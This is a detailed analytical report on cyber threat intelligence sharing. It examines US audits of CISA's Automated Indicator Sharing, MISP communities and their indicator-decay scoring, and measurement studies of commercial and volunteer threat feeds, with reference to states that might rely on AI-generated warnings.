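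CISA again agreed with every recommendation. The first was to set up a reliable way of counting indicators, and CISA offered the new opinion score as its answer. The auditors rejected this because scoring indicators does not count them. They closed the recommendation to finish AIS 2.0, which was running by then. The upgrade addressed part of the complaint by adding fields for context that the old version had restricted or left out, though the study by Jin and colleagues of public STIX data shows that producers often leave such fields empty when they are optional.

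### The fall after 2020

The fourth audit, published in September 2024, covered 2021 and 2022. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent.

The inspector general attributed the second fall mainly to a federal agency that stopped sharing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS. The audit does not name the agency or describe the concerns, and CISA did not answer The Record's questions about them. According to the next audit, the agency had contributed about 9 million indicators, and the federal collection shrank by 99 per cent after it left. AIS lost 9.1 million indicators in total between 2021 and 2022, so this withdrawal accounts for almost all of that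 drop and about four-fifths of the fall since 2020.

AIS also lost 169 participants between 2020 and 2022. The auditors criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors, and for pausing its promotion of AIS in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation found out about AIS only through its own research. The pause cannot have caused most of the losses, because 154 of the participants had left by the end of 2021. The auditors tried to interview CISA's senior leaders about the pause but did not succeed.

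The number of participants was also a poor guide to the amount of data shared. In 2021 the number of participants halved, but the number of indicators fell by only 18 per cent. The next year participants fell by a tenth, and indicators fell by 92 per cent because the one large contributor left.

That agency was free to leave because sharing under the Act is voluntary. Hundreds of recipients had depended on it, though they may not have known its name. A state that gave up advanced AI in exchange for another country's warnings would probably depend on a single main supplier from the beginning, so it would need a promise of continued supply, which AIS participants never had. The promise would have to cover cases where the supplier has security concerns about sharing, since the agency that left had apparently decided that sharing put it at risk.

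CISA accepted the 2024 audit's two recommendations, to recruit and retain contributors and to keep proper spending plans. It had told the auditors that it spent $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 on all its information sharing, but could not say how much of that went to AIS. It also said it would finish evaluating AIS and alternatives to it by 31 July 2025.

### A recovery from one company

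The number of indicators shared through AIS then recovered. The fifth audit, DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024 and reports a rise from about 1 million indicators to more than 10 million. Nearly all of the increase came from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined in March 2024 and passes on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 per cent of the public collection that year and 83 per cent of the federal one.

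Those shares work out to about 4.4 million indicators in each collection, almost certainly the same ones counted twice. Without the company, which was a new contributor, the public collection grew only slightly, from 514,000 indicators in 2023 to roughly 545,000 in 2024. That is the collection foreign governments can read. The federal collection grew more on the same basis, from about 525,000 to about 900,000.

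The number of participants recovered slightly in 2024 but stayed 65 per cent below its peak. The auditors concluded that CISA still relied too much on a few partners and had not done enough to find others. They kept open their earlier recommendation about recruitment. CISA said its new strategy, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, would bring in participants and measure the quality of what they share.

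The auditors asked 135 participants what they thought of AIS, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. None of the 25 federal agencies asked gave feedback. Those the auditors interviewed called AIS useful and effective for protecting their systems. These opinions are more favourable than those in the earlier interviews, and AIS 2.0 may be part of the reason. However, satisfied users are probably more likely to answer a survey, and participants that had left the programme could not answer.

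According to CISA officials, recipients said the number of indicators was less of a problem than picking out the ones that mattered to their industry. Some sensors have limited storage, so their owners have to choose, and many skip a feed that does not sort its entries by sector. This suggests that a provider could send a state a lot of material without overwhelming it, provided that each item was labelled with the kinds of organisation the threat concerned.

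### What agencies did with the feed

The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, 2025) combines the findings of inspectors general at seven departments and agencies for 2023 and 2024. It concluded that sharing had improved and was generally timely, but the details are mixed. In 2024 the Energy Department received 274,972 indicators and defensive measures through AIS, and the Justice Department received 123,172. These are about 5 and 2 per cent of what the federal collection held. While that collection grew tenfold, the Justice Department's intake fell by a third. The departments may have counted differently, but it looks as though most of the new material never reached their systems.

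The Commerce Department, which did use AIS, said that many indicators lacked the information needed to judge whether they were still relevant. It bought software to add the missing context. The first audit had recorded the same complaint in 2017, but Commerce was describing the feed after its 2022 upgrade.

The Treasury did not use AIS. Its central security operations team opted out of both versions, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (27 March 2026). The team said that AIS 2.0 still sent a high volume of indicators that the team could not act on. It got the department's indicators instead from AlienVault, the sharing platform whose data Ali and colleagues examined.

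The team's other criticisms went beyond AIS. It said many partners sent vague or inaccurate reports based on an outdated idea of the threats, in numbers that could overwhelm a security team. Some passed on information from a trusted third party without checking it, and when the Treasury investigated, it found no threat. The team argued that a sharing system with fewer checks on uploads will contain more bad indicators. It now takes indicators only from sources with a good record. By comparison, the team itself issued only four early warnings in two years.

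In May 2024, a second Treasury office built a narrower feed that combined government and open sources for banks and other financial firms. This fits reports from CISA officials that recipients prefer data chosen for their sector.

The Act asks agencies to share information in real time or as quickly as is operationally practical. DHS auditors checked 34 indicators from 2023 and 2024 against that standard and judged that CISA had shared them on time. But the Treasury's security team said that information from CISA arrived several weeks or months after the attackers had become active. Both accounts can be right, because the auditors timed CISA's handling of the information, while the Treasury team counted from the start of the attack. The Treasury's other office said its information came in good time, so the delay may not have been general.

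The Treasury's auditors found that none of this had seriously harmed the department's ability to share, and its management said the department had suffered no adverse effects. An organisation with its own analysts and several other sources can do without AIS, but a small state with no other source could not replace it so easily.

### No settled plan, and a law on short extensions

The 2025 audit's main finding was that CISA had no final plan for AIS after 30 September 2025, when the part of the Act that covers information sharing was due to expire. During the audit, CISA officials could not produce any document describing such a plan. They later supplied an outline, but senior leaders had not approved it. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, and officials said its future would depend on funding and the leadership's priorities.

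Ten years after the Act, CISA agreed to weigh the costs and benefits of keeping AIS, its main sharing service. It said it had no immediate or near-term plans to close the service, even if the Act expired. It set 30 June 2026 as the date for finishing the evaluation, eleven months later than the date it had given in 2024 for its earlier evaluation.

The Act then expired, as American Security Project's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 2015 Expired* reported. Congress revived it for a few months at a time. By December 2025 it was due to end on 30 January 2026, and a later extension runs to 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has also included a provision on the law, Section 1706, in its annual defence bill, which the Senate would still have to accept.

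When the law expires, companies lose liability protection for new sharing, so their lawyers may tell them to stop contributing until Congress acts. AIS is not shut down, and information shared earlier stays protected. CISA officials expected fewer indicators if the law lapsed. Before the first lapse, a technology executive quoted in Security Magazine said policymakers feared losing up to 90 per cent of alerts.

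Nobody has published evidence that this happened, and the annual totals would be a poor way to check. The inspector general's counts stop at the end of 2024, and the Act was in force throughout the period they cover. Even so, the yearly total fell by 92 per cent in 2022 and rose almost tenfold in 2024, each time because of a single participant. Swings that large could hide the effect of a lapse of a few weeks. A better test would compare monthly submissions from companies before, during and after a lapse, leaving out the largest contributor.

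The earlier record suggests that legal protection alone was never enough, since nearly two-thirds of participants left AIS while they had it. The Justice Department reported that in 2023 and 2024 some companies still believed that sharing could raise antitrust problems or bring trouble with regulators. Removing the protection could well make these companies more cautious, but restoring it would not address the complaints about quality. If Congress keeps the reporting requirement, the inspectors' next joint review will cover 2025 and 2026 and be due in December 2027.

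## MISP communities, where members correct each other's data

MISP is free software for storing and exchanging threat information. It is designed to let any member of a sharing group, called a community, add data, suggest changes to other members' data and feed the result into security tools. A community can use one server or several linked ones. Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing could also contribute, but hardly any did, so MISP is a better case for studying whether recipients improve the data they receive. The answer matters to a state that would receive AI-generated warnings and send nothing back.

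### From a home project to NATO

In May 2011 Christophe Vandeplas, who worked for Belgian Defence, was tired of receiving indicators in emails and PDF files that programs could not read. According to the MISP Project's own history, he wrote a prototype at home called CyDefSIG (Cyber Defence Signatures). Belgian Defence began using it that August, while it still ran on his personal server. He first presented it to NATO in January 2012. NATO staff compared it with commercial products and seem to have liked its openness. Some months later they hired a full-time developer.

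Dulaunoy (2024), in *MISP Open Source Threat Intelligence and Sharing Platform*, recalls that in 2012 members of a working group found that several of them had been analysing the same malware. The group adopted an early version of MISP to avoid repeating each other's work.

MISP's developers released its code under an open licence, so any organisation can run a copy for free. Andras Iklody, whom NATO originally hired, leads development at the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL). CIRCL also runs several large MISP communities, according to the MISP Project.

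### The path of one event

Suppose the Belgian national response team investigates a SharePoint break-in like those of July 2025. It opens an event, which is MISP's record of one incident or threat, and adds a date, a description and a threat level. It records the technical details as attributes, each with a category, a type and a value, for example "network activity", "destination address" and the address itself. By 2018 MISP had about 140 attribute types. Some had little to do with hacking, such as those for the bank accounts of money mules, who move stolen money for criminals. Accounting software can fetch these attributes and warn a clerk who is about to pay one of the accounts.

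*Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues, 2019) describes a box where an analyst can paste raw notes instead of typing each attribute into a form. The software picks out whatever looks like an address or a hash, and the analyst confirms it. This removes one of the obstacles that kept smaller organisations from contributing to the US feed.

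The team then chooses who can see the event. Iklody and colleagues list five settings:

| Setting | Who can see the event |
|---|---|
| Organisation only | The organisation that created it |
| This community | All members of the same server |
| Connected communities | Members of that server and of servers directly linked to it |
| All communities | Members of any server the event can reach, through any number of links |
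| Sharing group | A chosen list of organisations, such as a country's banks |

The server enforces these settings, whereas the effect of a Traffic Light Protocol label depends on readers obeying it. The team can also share only some of the attributes. If it does not want its name on the event, it can ask another organisation to publish on its behalf, which the MISP Project calls delegation.

The Belgian server can push the event to a linked server, or the linked server can pull it. An administrator can also pick individual events by hand.

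Suppose a Dutch hospital belongs to a linked community. Its intrusion detection system downloads the latest signatures from the local MISP server and adds them to its own rules. When a rule matches, the system can send a sighting back to that server, which passes it on to the other servers.

A Spanish member may notice that the listed address belongs to a hosting company with thousands of innocent customers. The member cannot edit the Belgian event, but it can submit a proposal, which the Belgian team accepts or rejects. It can also comment on the event or publish its own event extending the first. As in STIX, only the producer can change its own event, but other members can see the objection.

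### Tools against bad data

Carnegie Mellon University (2021) warns that outdated or incorrect entries on a sharing platform can cause outages instead of preventing attacks.

**Warning lists** hold values that are nearly always harmless, such as the addresses of public name servers and the domains of popular websites. Malware often contacts a popular site to check for an internet connection, so an analyst who pastes in a full traffic log will include that site along with the attacker's address. MISP marks any attribute that matches a list, and a person decides what to do with it, because attackers sometimes misuse popular services. CISA's allow list does a similar job centrally for the US feed. Neither method is likely to cover a harmless site that matters in only one country, such as a small state's tax portal, unless somebody there adds it.

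**Taxonomies** are shared vocabularies of tags, each made up of a namespace, a predicate and a value. The NATO tag for "unclassified" has the namespace "nato", the predicate "classification" and the value "NU". By 2018 the public collection had 47 taxonomies, some of which let a producer state how confident it is. In MISP's own vocabulary, "completely confident" counts as 100, "usually confident" as 75 and "fairly confident" as 50. Members reuse one another's tags. In the largest study of a MISP community, *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats*, Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2022) counted 3,786 different tags that members had applied 116,407 times.

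Correlation links events that contain the same value. In January 2018, a community that CIRCL runs for the private sector had 8,686 events with 260,896 correlations. Iklody and colleagues consider this feature a major reason to share, because producers find out whether anyone else has encountered the same threat. A correlation is less informative when the shared value is a common, harmless address, so the feature works better if warning lists catch such addresses first.

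**Sightings** record that a member saw an attribute on its network, that the attribute was a false positive, or that it will expire on a given date. Both people and security tools can enter them.

People still write much of the context in MISP data by hand. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), which used public MISP data from CIRCL, found that analysts had manually entered the fields that best indicated how serious a threat was, which made automated scoring impractical. An AI system could easily write such context, but recipients would then have to judge explanations that no analyst may have checked.

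### A score that falls with age

Iklody and colleagues designed a formula for deciding when to stop using an indicator:

```
score = base score × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))
```

The base score, from 0 to 100, is the value of a fresh indicator. `t` is the time since the last sighting, `τ` (tau) is the time at which the score should reach zero, and `δ` (delta) sets how the score falls. With δ at 1, it falls in a straight line. A higher δ makes it drop quickly at first, and a lower one keeps it high for most of the indicator's life. The developers rejected a simple exponential curve because it always falls fastest at the start and never reaches zero.

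The base score combines the producer's confidence tags with the recipient's trust in the producer:

```
base score = w × tags + (100 − w) × source confidence
```

Both `tags` and `source confidence` run from 0 to 1, and the weight `w` sets their relative importance. Suppose a producer marks an address "usually confident", which sets `tags` to 0.75, and the recipient rates the producer at 0.85. With equal weights, the base score is 50 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.85 = 80.

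If the address has a life of 30 days, t/τ is one half on day 15. Under a slow setting, δ = 0.3, the exponent is 3.33 and one half to that power is about 0.10, so the score is still 72. Under a fast setting, δ = 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the power is about 0.71, so the score is 23.

| Day | Slow (δ = 0.3) | Straight line (δ = 1) | Fast (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 67 | 47 |
| 15 | 72 | 40 | 23 |
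| 25 | 36 | 13 | 7 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firewall that blocked only addresses scoring above 50 would block this one for about 22 days under the slow setting and four days under the fast one. A new sighting on day 15 would reset `t` to zero and the score to 80.

Both papers by the MISP developers contain an error that affects anyone who copies their settings. Iklody and colleagues want the score of a hacked web server's address to halve two days into its seven-day life, and they give δ as 0.55. With that value, their formula leaves 72 of the original 80 points after two days. Halving the score requires a δ of about 1.8. Mokaddem and colleagues repeat the example, and for phishing pages they give a δ of 1.3 where the formula needs about 0.74. Each printed value is close to the reciprocal of the correct δ, so the developers seem to have solved for the exponent, 1/δ, and labeled it δ.

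The phishing figures come from a real dataset of 583,783 web addresses with 92.7 million sightings between May 2017 and May 2018. Mokaddem and colleagues used the gaps between sightings to estimate when each page had died. Most had died within a week, and of those, about nine in ten died within five days and half within three. They set τ to five days and simulated a detection system that dropped entries as their scores fell. Over two months it removed nearly 60 per cent of the entries correctly and 40 per cent too early.

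Some of those early removals may come from the slip, since scores fell faster than the developers intended if the simulation used 1.3. The paper doesn't make clear which value the program used. Other removals would have happened anyway, because the developers tuned the formula to short-lived pages and set aside the long-lived ones as outliers. Dropping entries early can still make sense for a detection system that can hold only a limited number of rules.

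Communities struggle to supply one of the formula's inputs, an estimate of how far to trust each source, and the developers left that estimate to future research. *Who Shares What?* (2024) cites interviews in which practitioners described informal ways of judging the quality of threat intelligence. Events can also pass through several servers before they reach a reader who knows nothing about the producer, and Iklody and colleagues warn that an adversary could use this to spread false information.

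The score's other input is sightings. The phishing dataset had about 159 for each address, but CIRCL's private-sector community had recorded only 10,219 for 1,048,405 attributes by January 2018. At most 1 per cent of its attributes had therefore been sighted, and fewer if some had been sighted several times. That figure is still about eighteen times the rate that Jin and colleagues found in public STIX 2 data. For attributes with no sightings, the score could only fall from the start.

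The low figure does not mean that 99 per cent of the attributes were wrong or useless. The sightings came from only eight sources, among them incident response systems and honeypots (decoy computers that attract attackers), in a community of 845 member organisations, so most members were probably not reporting at all. For the same reason, the number of confirmed false positives, 30 in a million attributes, cannot be used to measure precision.

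### Who contributes and who only reads

In the same community, members had 54,347 active proposals and had written 407 discussion posts. That is one proposal for every nineteen attributes, which suggests a lot of work on other people's data. It is uncertain how many errors the proposals removed, because a proposal can add a new attribute as well as correct an old one, and Iklody and colleagues do not separate the two. "Active" probably also means that the producers had not yet decided on them.

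Gillard and colleagues examined the whole history, up to 8 February 2022, of what appears to be the same CIRCL community. By then it had grown to 1,908 organisations, which had contributed 39,639 events and about 9.1 million attributes. About three-quarters of the organisations (1,423) had never shared an event with the whole community, though some may have shared within private groups that the researchers could not see.

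The remaining 485 also contributed very unequally. Ten organisations supplied two-thirds of all events, and the largest supplied 19 per cent. The community therefore depended on a small core, but less heavily than the US feed depended on a single company in 2024. The share of members that contributed was also higher, at 25 per cent, compared with under 4 per cent of AIS participants in 2018. That comparison favours MISP, because the MISP figure counts members that had ever contributed, while the AIS figure covers a single year.

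A member who uses shared indicators without contributing any is what economists call a free rider. Free riding does less harm here than it would with a limited resource, because a hospital that reads an indicator leaves it available to everyone else, but the community still loses whatever the hospital could have added. A contribution quota would not necessarily fix this, because a member can look generous by uploading raw, unchecked logs. *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) makes this point and proposes scoring contributions by whether they are correct, relevant to others, useful for detection and new. Judging correctness requires a trusted reference set, though, and the scanning services that might provide one disagree widely.

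Gillard and colleagues also examined whether larger communities finish their work sooner. For the 22,423 events that members had marked as complete, they measured the time from each event's creation to its last change. In a regression, doubling the number of member organisations was associated with a completion time about 21 per cent shorter, and doubling the number of events that the producer had already completed was associated with a time about 35 per cent shorter. Events with more tags and attributes took longer, while those that reused attributes from earlier events took slightly less time.

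These results fit the idea that members help one another, but the measure makes recent events look quicker to complete. An event from 2016 had six years in which somebody could make a late change, while one from 2021 had about a year. Membership grew steadily over the same period, so newer events would look quicker in a larger community even if the new members did nothing. The researchers say they could not establish causality, and they had to drop one variable, the number of events open at the same time, because it was too closely correlated with the number of members. Completion time also runs only until an event stops changing, so it does not show when a recipient blocked the attack.

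### Useful, but hard to learn

*What's in a Cyber Threat Intelligence sharing platform?* (Stojkovski, Lenzini and colleagues, 2021) studied 74 current and prospective MISP users, most of them security analysts. Sixty-four rated MISP from −3 to +3 between pairs of opposite words, and 42 completed sentences such as "The problem with MISP is …".

The ratings were high on the whole. MISP scored 2.3 on the scale from inferior to valuable, 1.6 from inefficient to efficient, and −0.3 from complicated to easy. Its overall clarity score of 0.51 was in the bottom quarter of 452 products that other researchers had rated with the same questionnaire, but its score for how stimulating it was to use was in the top tenth. When completing the unfinished sentences, one person reported feeling "overwhelmed with the amount and type of data", and others complained of a steep learning curve or long searches for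 what they needed. Several valued belonging to a community of people like themselves.

MISP therefore leaves members to deal with the volume of data themselves. They can filter by tag, sector or score, but they must first learn how. Stojkovski and colleagues also think unclear controls could affect what people share. A user who cannot tell who will see an event may leak something sensitive or, to be safe, share nothing.

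The sample probably leans towards people with some commitment to MISP. The researchers reached users through training sessions in late 2019 and early 2020, and their online survey drew only 12 replies in more than a year. Organisations that had tried MISP and given up were unlikely to take part. Sixty-six of the 74 participants had a technical background, so a ministry with no security staff might find the software even harder to use.

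### Communities that link states

NATO turned Belgium's project into a joint one in November 2013. *Sharing malware information to defeat cyber attacks* (NATO, 2013) announced that Belgium would lead it and that some nations already shared the Belgian platform with NATO's incident response centre. The aim was a system open to all NATO nations, which would exchange the technical traits of malware without having to reveal the details of an attack. Through it, they would commit to sharing their information. This is a large difference from the US feed, whose biggest contributor could simply leave. But the announcement only describes a plan, and NATO has reason not to disclose how well its members kept the commitment.

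CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's own institutions, adopted MISP early, and the EU co-financed the developers' work on scoring. *The Use of Public Data and Free Tools in National CSIRTs' Operational Practices* (2023), a review of how national response teams work, found that teams around the world exchange indicators through MISP. Some groups of national teams also offer one another training and joint exercises. Figures for regional networks in the Americas, Africa and Asia are much scarcer than for Luxembourg's community, so what their smaller members gain must largely be inferred.

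The clearest benefit of MISP is that the software is free, although a team still needs somebody who can run it. *Using the MISP Platform to Collect Incident Data*, a preprint from May 2025, concludes that MISP can be a workable basis for sharing among organisations that cannot afford commercial threat intelligence, with staff entering some data from reports and scripts cleaning and loading the rest. The preprint also calls the software user-friendly, but the earlier user study gives some reason to doubt this.

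Small teams can also contribute a great deal. In Gillard and colleagues' data, the second-largest contributor had only two user accounts and supplied 14 per cent of all events. Another of the top ten had a single account. These accounts may have belonged to automated systems or to a few people at a large institution. Organisations are identified only by number, so the data don't show whether any of them was a small state.

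The number of organisations using MISP today is uncertain because anyone can run a private server without telling the developers. Stojkovski and colleagues put the number for 2021 at more than 6,000. MISP began in Europe, but its users now include large institutions elsewhere, such as the US Treasury. A March 2026 audit by the Treasury Office of Inspector General describes how the department's central security team puts all its sources of threat information into MISP, which tags each item by source. The team then converts the data for a tool that searches the department's current and past logs for matches.

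### Does sharing in both directions explain the results?

The Treasury mostly receives indicators, and its team shares only when it finds a new one that recipients can act on. MISP is still useful to it for sorting and searching other people's data. Three-quarters of the organisations in CIRCL's community also seem to read without contributing, and new ones kept joining at about five a week between 2015 and 2022. A state that received AI-generated warnings could use MISP in the same way.

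The US feed showed that permission to contribute is not enough to produce a working exchange. MISP makes contributing easier and shows contributors how their data correlates with other members' data, which may explain some of the difference between the two. But MISP members also joined through professional circles in which many already knew one another, and no comparison has separated these possible causes.

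Recorded corrections are also rarer than MISP's design suggests. At most 1 per cent of attributes have sightings, and there are 30 confirmed false positives, so feedback cannot have checked most of the data. Having many producers may matter more. When a Belgian team and a Dutch bank separately report the same address, a third member has two reasons to believe the report. A state that took all its warnings from one AI provider would lack this independent confirmation, even if it could easily comment on the warnings.

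A provider that shares only its AI system's output could still accept sightings and proposals from the states it supplies. It would have good reason to, because it cannot measure false alarms on foreign networks by itself. But a state would have to tell a foreign provider which attacks had reached its systems, and it might regard that information as secret. It could ask a neighbour to publish on its behalf, but this would hide little if only a handful of states belonged to the scheme.

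States could more easily report false positives, because they can say that a rule flagged an ordinary payroll program without admitting to an intrusion. The provider could then correct the rule for every other recipient. States would still need staff who can tell a false alarm from a real one.

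## Commercial feeds and a volunteer coalition, measured

Threat intelligence feeds are regularly updated lists of indicators that companies sell and volunteers give away. Independent confirmation is rare in these feeds, though MISP members can sometimes give it to one another. Three studies published between 2019 and 2022 compared feeds with one another and with outside records of attacks. Their results suggest how much a state could miss if it took all its warnings from one provider.

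### Six measures for comparing feeds

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, downloaded every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Some were public blocklists. Others came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of organisations share threat data, and from two paid services, one that rates addresses and one that combines more than a hundred other sources. The researchers grouped the address feeds by the kind of activity they were said to track, such as sending spam or scanning the internet for weak computers, so that they could compare similar feeds.

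They defined six measures. Volume is the number of different indicators in a feed. Differential contribution is the share of feed A that feed B lacks, and exclusive contribution is the share of A that no other feed has. In the formulas, `A \ B` means the items in A that are not in B, and the vertical bars count items:

```
differential contribution of A against B = |A \ B| / |A|
exclusive contribution of A = |A \ all other feeds| / |A|
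```

Suppose feed A lists 1,000 addresses, feed B lists 10,000, and they share 100. The differential contribution of A against B is 90 per cent, and that of B against A is 99 per cent. A subscriber who already has A and is thinking of buying B needs the 99 per cent figure.

A feed's latency for an indicator is the time between the indicator's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in that feed. The first feed to list an indicator therefore has a latency of zero, even if it did so weeks after the attack, and the measure works only for indicators that appear in at least two feeds.

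Accuracy here means precision. Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so the researchers compiled a list of addresses that clearly did not belong in a feed and checked how many each feed contained. This gives only an upper limit on accuracy, since the check can miss many other mistakes. Measuring coverage requires an outside record of the real threats, and the researchers had a good one only for scanning.

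### Most addresses appeared in only one feed

The address feeds differed greatly in size, and they shared little:

| Activity | Feeds | Addresses in largest feed | Addresses in smallest feed | Addresses that only one feed listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 9 | 425,967 | 1,572 | 73% |
| Guessing passwords | 9 | 542,167 | 10,142 | 88% |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 8 | 180,034 | 2,600 | over 97% |
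| Malware servers | 11 | 234,470 | 185 | over 97% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 5 | 305,020 | 737 | over 97% |
| Spam | 5 | 543,583 | 11,292 | over 97% |

Small feeds could list addresses that larger ones lacked. One malware feed had only 865 addresses, but 61 per cent of them appeared in no other malware feed. The addresses of scanners and password guessers turned up in several feeds more often, probably because they contact huge numbers of computers.

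Li and colleagues tested the feeds' accuracy by looking for three kinds of address that would be wrong or disruptive to block: addresses that no network was then announcing to the rest of the internet, addresses of consistently popular websites, and addresses of content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated sites from shared machines. Thirty-three of the 47 feeds contained at least one unannounced address, and in 13 feeds these made up more than 1 per cent of new entries. In one spam feed the share was 79 per cent, but its producer may have included them on purpose, since some spam lists block address ranges that criminals own but are not currently using. Twenty-one feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites. A firewall that automatically blocked everything in these feeds could have cut users off from GitHub, Dropbox or Bing.

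To measure coverage, the researchers used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses run from the University of California, San Diego. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so traffic arriving there shows who is scanning the internet. Between January and March 2018 the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The nine scanning feeds together listed 425,286 addresses, and about 85 per cent of these matched the telescope's record, but the matches made up less than 2 per cent of the scanners it recorded. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10 per cent.

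These feeds were therefore fairly precise but had very poor coverage. The poor coverage is less serious than it looks from the percentage, because many scanners look for old flaws that a well-maintained server no longer has. The telescope also cannot detect attackers who choose their victims carefully and never touch an unused address, so it does not measure coverage of the most dangerous attacks.

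Most of the scanning feeds listed addresses a median of one to three days after the telescope detected them. A small feed could be as fast as one ten times its size. The researchers found no reliable link between a feed's volume, speed and accuracy, so a buyer could not judge a feed by its size.

The researchers had data on 43 of the address feeds from two years earlier, January to August 2016. More than 90 per cent of those addresses were also in only one feed, although many of the feeds had since grown or shrunk several times over.

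### File hashes overlapped even less

The eight hash feeds used different kinds of fingerprint, so Li and colleagues first converted them to one kind where they could. The largest feed, from ThreatExchange, had 944,257 hashes and shared almost none of them with the other seven. Even in the two feeds with the most overlap, 72 and 77 per cent of the hashes were unique.

The researchers then looked up the hashes on VirusTotal. In the second-largest feed, 99.9 per cent were flagged by at least one security product there, compared with only 12 per cent of a sample from the ThreatExchange feed. (The paper's text gives 37 per cent, but its table shows that as the share of files VirusTotal had no record of.) The low share could mean that the ThreatExchange feed was poor, or that it contained threats aimed at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions, that few others had encountered. The feed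 listed many of its files before they reached VirusTotal, which favours the second explanation but doesn't settle it. Fewer than 1 per cent of the hashes in any feed belonged to well-known legitimate software.

Speed varied more for hashes than for addresses. In three feeds, the median file appeared on the same day as on VirusTotal. In another feed, a quarter of the files appeared at least 1,680 days (more than four and a half years) later than on VirusTotal.

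### Two expensive services and the same attackers

The paid feeds in that comparison were at the cheap end, costing $1,000 to $10,000 a year. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two market leaders of the kind that charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000. Researchers seldom see such data because licences forbid customers to share it. One of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both services, analysed the data on its premises and gave the rest of the team only the totals. The vendors remain anonymous.

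The two services supplied 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators between 2013 and 2018. Vendors invent their own names for groups of attackers, so the team used a public reference list to match them. Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same groups. For an average group, only 2.8 per cent of the internet addresses, 4.0 per cent of the domain names and 2.5 per cent of the file hashes appeared in both services. The highest overlap in addresses for any group was 21 per cent, and a handful of groups accounted for most of the overlap.

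Bouwman and colleagues also compared everything the two vendors sent on the customer's chosen topics during five months of 2018. The two feeds shared 44 indicators, which were 13 per cent of the smaller vendor's and 1.3 per cent of the larger vendor's. The researchers counted each indicator as valid for 360 days, which should have made overlap easier to find.

Open feeds also contained almost none of the paid indicators. In October 2018 the researchers collected nearly 188,000 indicators from four open feeds that others often copy, and only 13 matched a paid indicator. However, 83 per cent of one open feed's entries also appeared in AlienVault's, probably because of copying or shared sources. Overlap that arises in this way gives a recipient no independent confirmation.

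When both vendors listed an indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month after the faster one, on average. One vendor was first in 16 cases, by an average of 45 days, and the other was first in 28. A month is a long time in an attack, but the estimate rests on very few indicators, and it measures how far one vendor lagged behind the other, not how far either lagged behind the attacker. The paid services were ahead of open feeds in five of the 13 shared cases, but 13 cases are too few to say which kind was faster.

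The study covered two vendors, one customer and three to five of each vendor's topics, so the exact percentages could differ elsewhere. Mistakes in matching group names could also have lowered the overlap per group.

### What the customers valued

The same researchers interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence, eleven in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Thirteen used it to detect attacks on their networks. All of them valued the context it gave them, such as who was behind an alarm. Only seven mentioned coverage of the threats relevant to them, and they mostly meant information about their own sector or region, not a complete list of an attacker's addresses. Three mentioned price.

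Customers mainly wanted to save their analysts' time. The head of security operations at an internet provider said that one commercial source had a negative value because checking its false alarms took so long. Customers therefore preferred small, selective feeds and described them as more accurate. Such feeds may also miss more attacks, which are harder for customers to notice than false alarms. Bouwman told Dark Reading, in *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*, that buyers do not know what they are buying. The paper suggests that vendors may not know how well they track an attacker either, because they have no complete record to compare their data with.

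One bank tested four vendors after encountering an advanced attacker. Its team asked each vendor separately what it knew and compared the answers with the bank's own evidence. One vendor had nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right. After repeating the test a few times, the bank chose to work with those two.

### Four thousand volunteers

If companies' secrecy causes the low overlap, pooling everyone's data should help. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition tried this on an unusual scale. Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded it on 19 March 2020 as a chat group for people who wanted to stop criminals from exploiting the pandemic. Within three months it had more than 4,000 members. Anyone could join, and its list of malicious domains was free to everyone.

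For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition openly as researchers and followed its work. Of the 738 people admitted to its group for sharing machine-readable indicators, 47 contributed any, and ten of those supplied 90 per cent. Security companies provided the vast majority of the domains on the published list, and the group provided only 1.2 per cent. Sophos' *lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) explains that the organisers narrowed the work to suit volunteers, who had jobs and families. The coalition published the list and a weekly advisory and held online meetings, but left to others more demanding work, such as helping the police take down criminal websites.

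The coalition needed a way to check submissions from strangers. Volunteers first did this by hand, then the organisers automated it. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the coalition was running more than 100 million pieces of data a day through about 70 security products. If at least ten products flagged a domain, it went on the list. Volunteers reviewed domains with slightly fewer flags, and the coalition left out the rest.

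Requiring ten detections before listing a domain kept mistakes low. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 newly listed domains within four hours of their listing and found three legitimate ones. But the rule also excluded most of what volunteers could add, because a domain that only one person has noticed cannot already have ten detections. Only 5 per cent of the domains submitted through the group reached the list. Just 21 products detected more than one in twenty of the list's pandemic-related domains, so the threshold in effect required about half of them to have already detected a domain before it could be listed.

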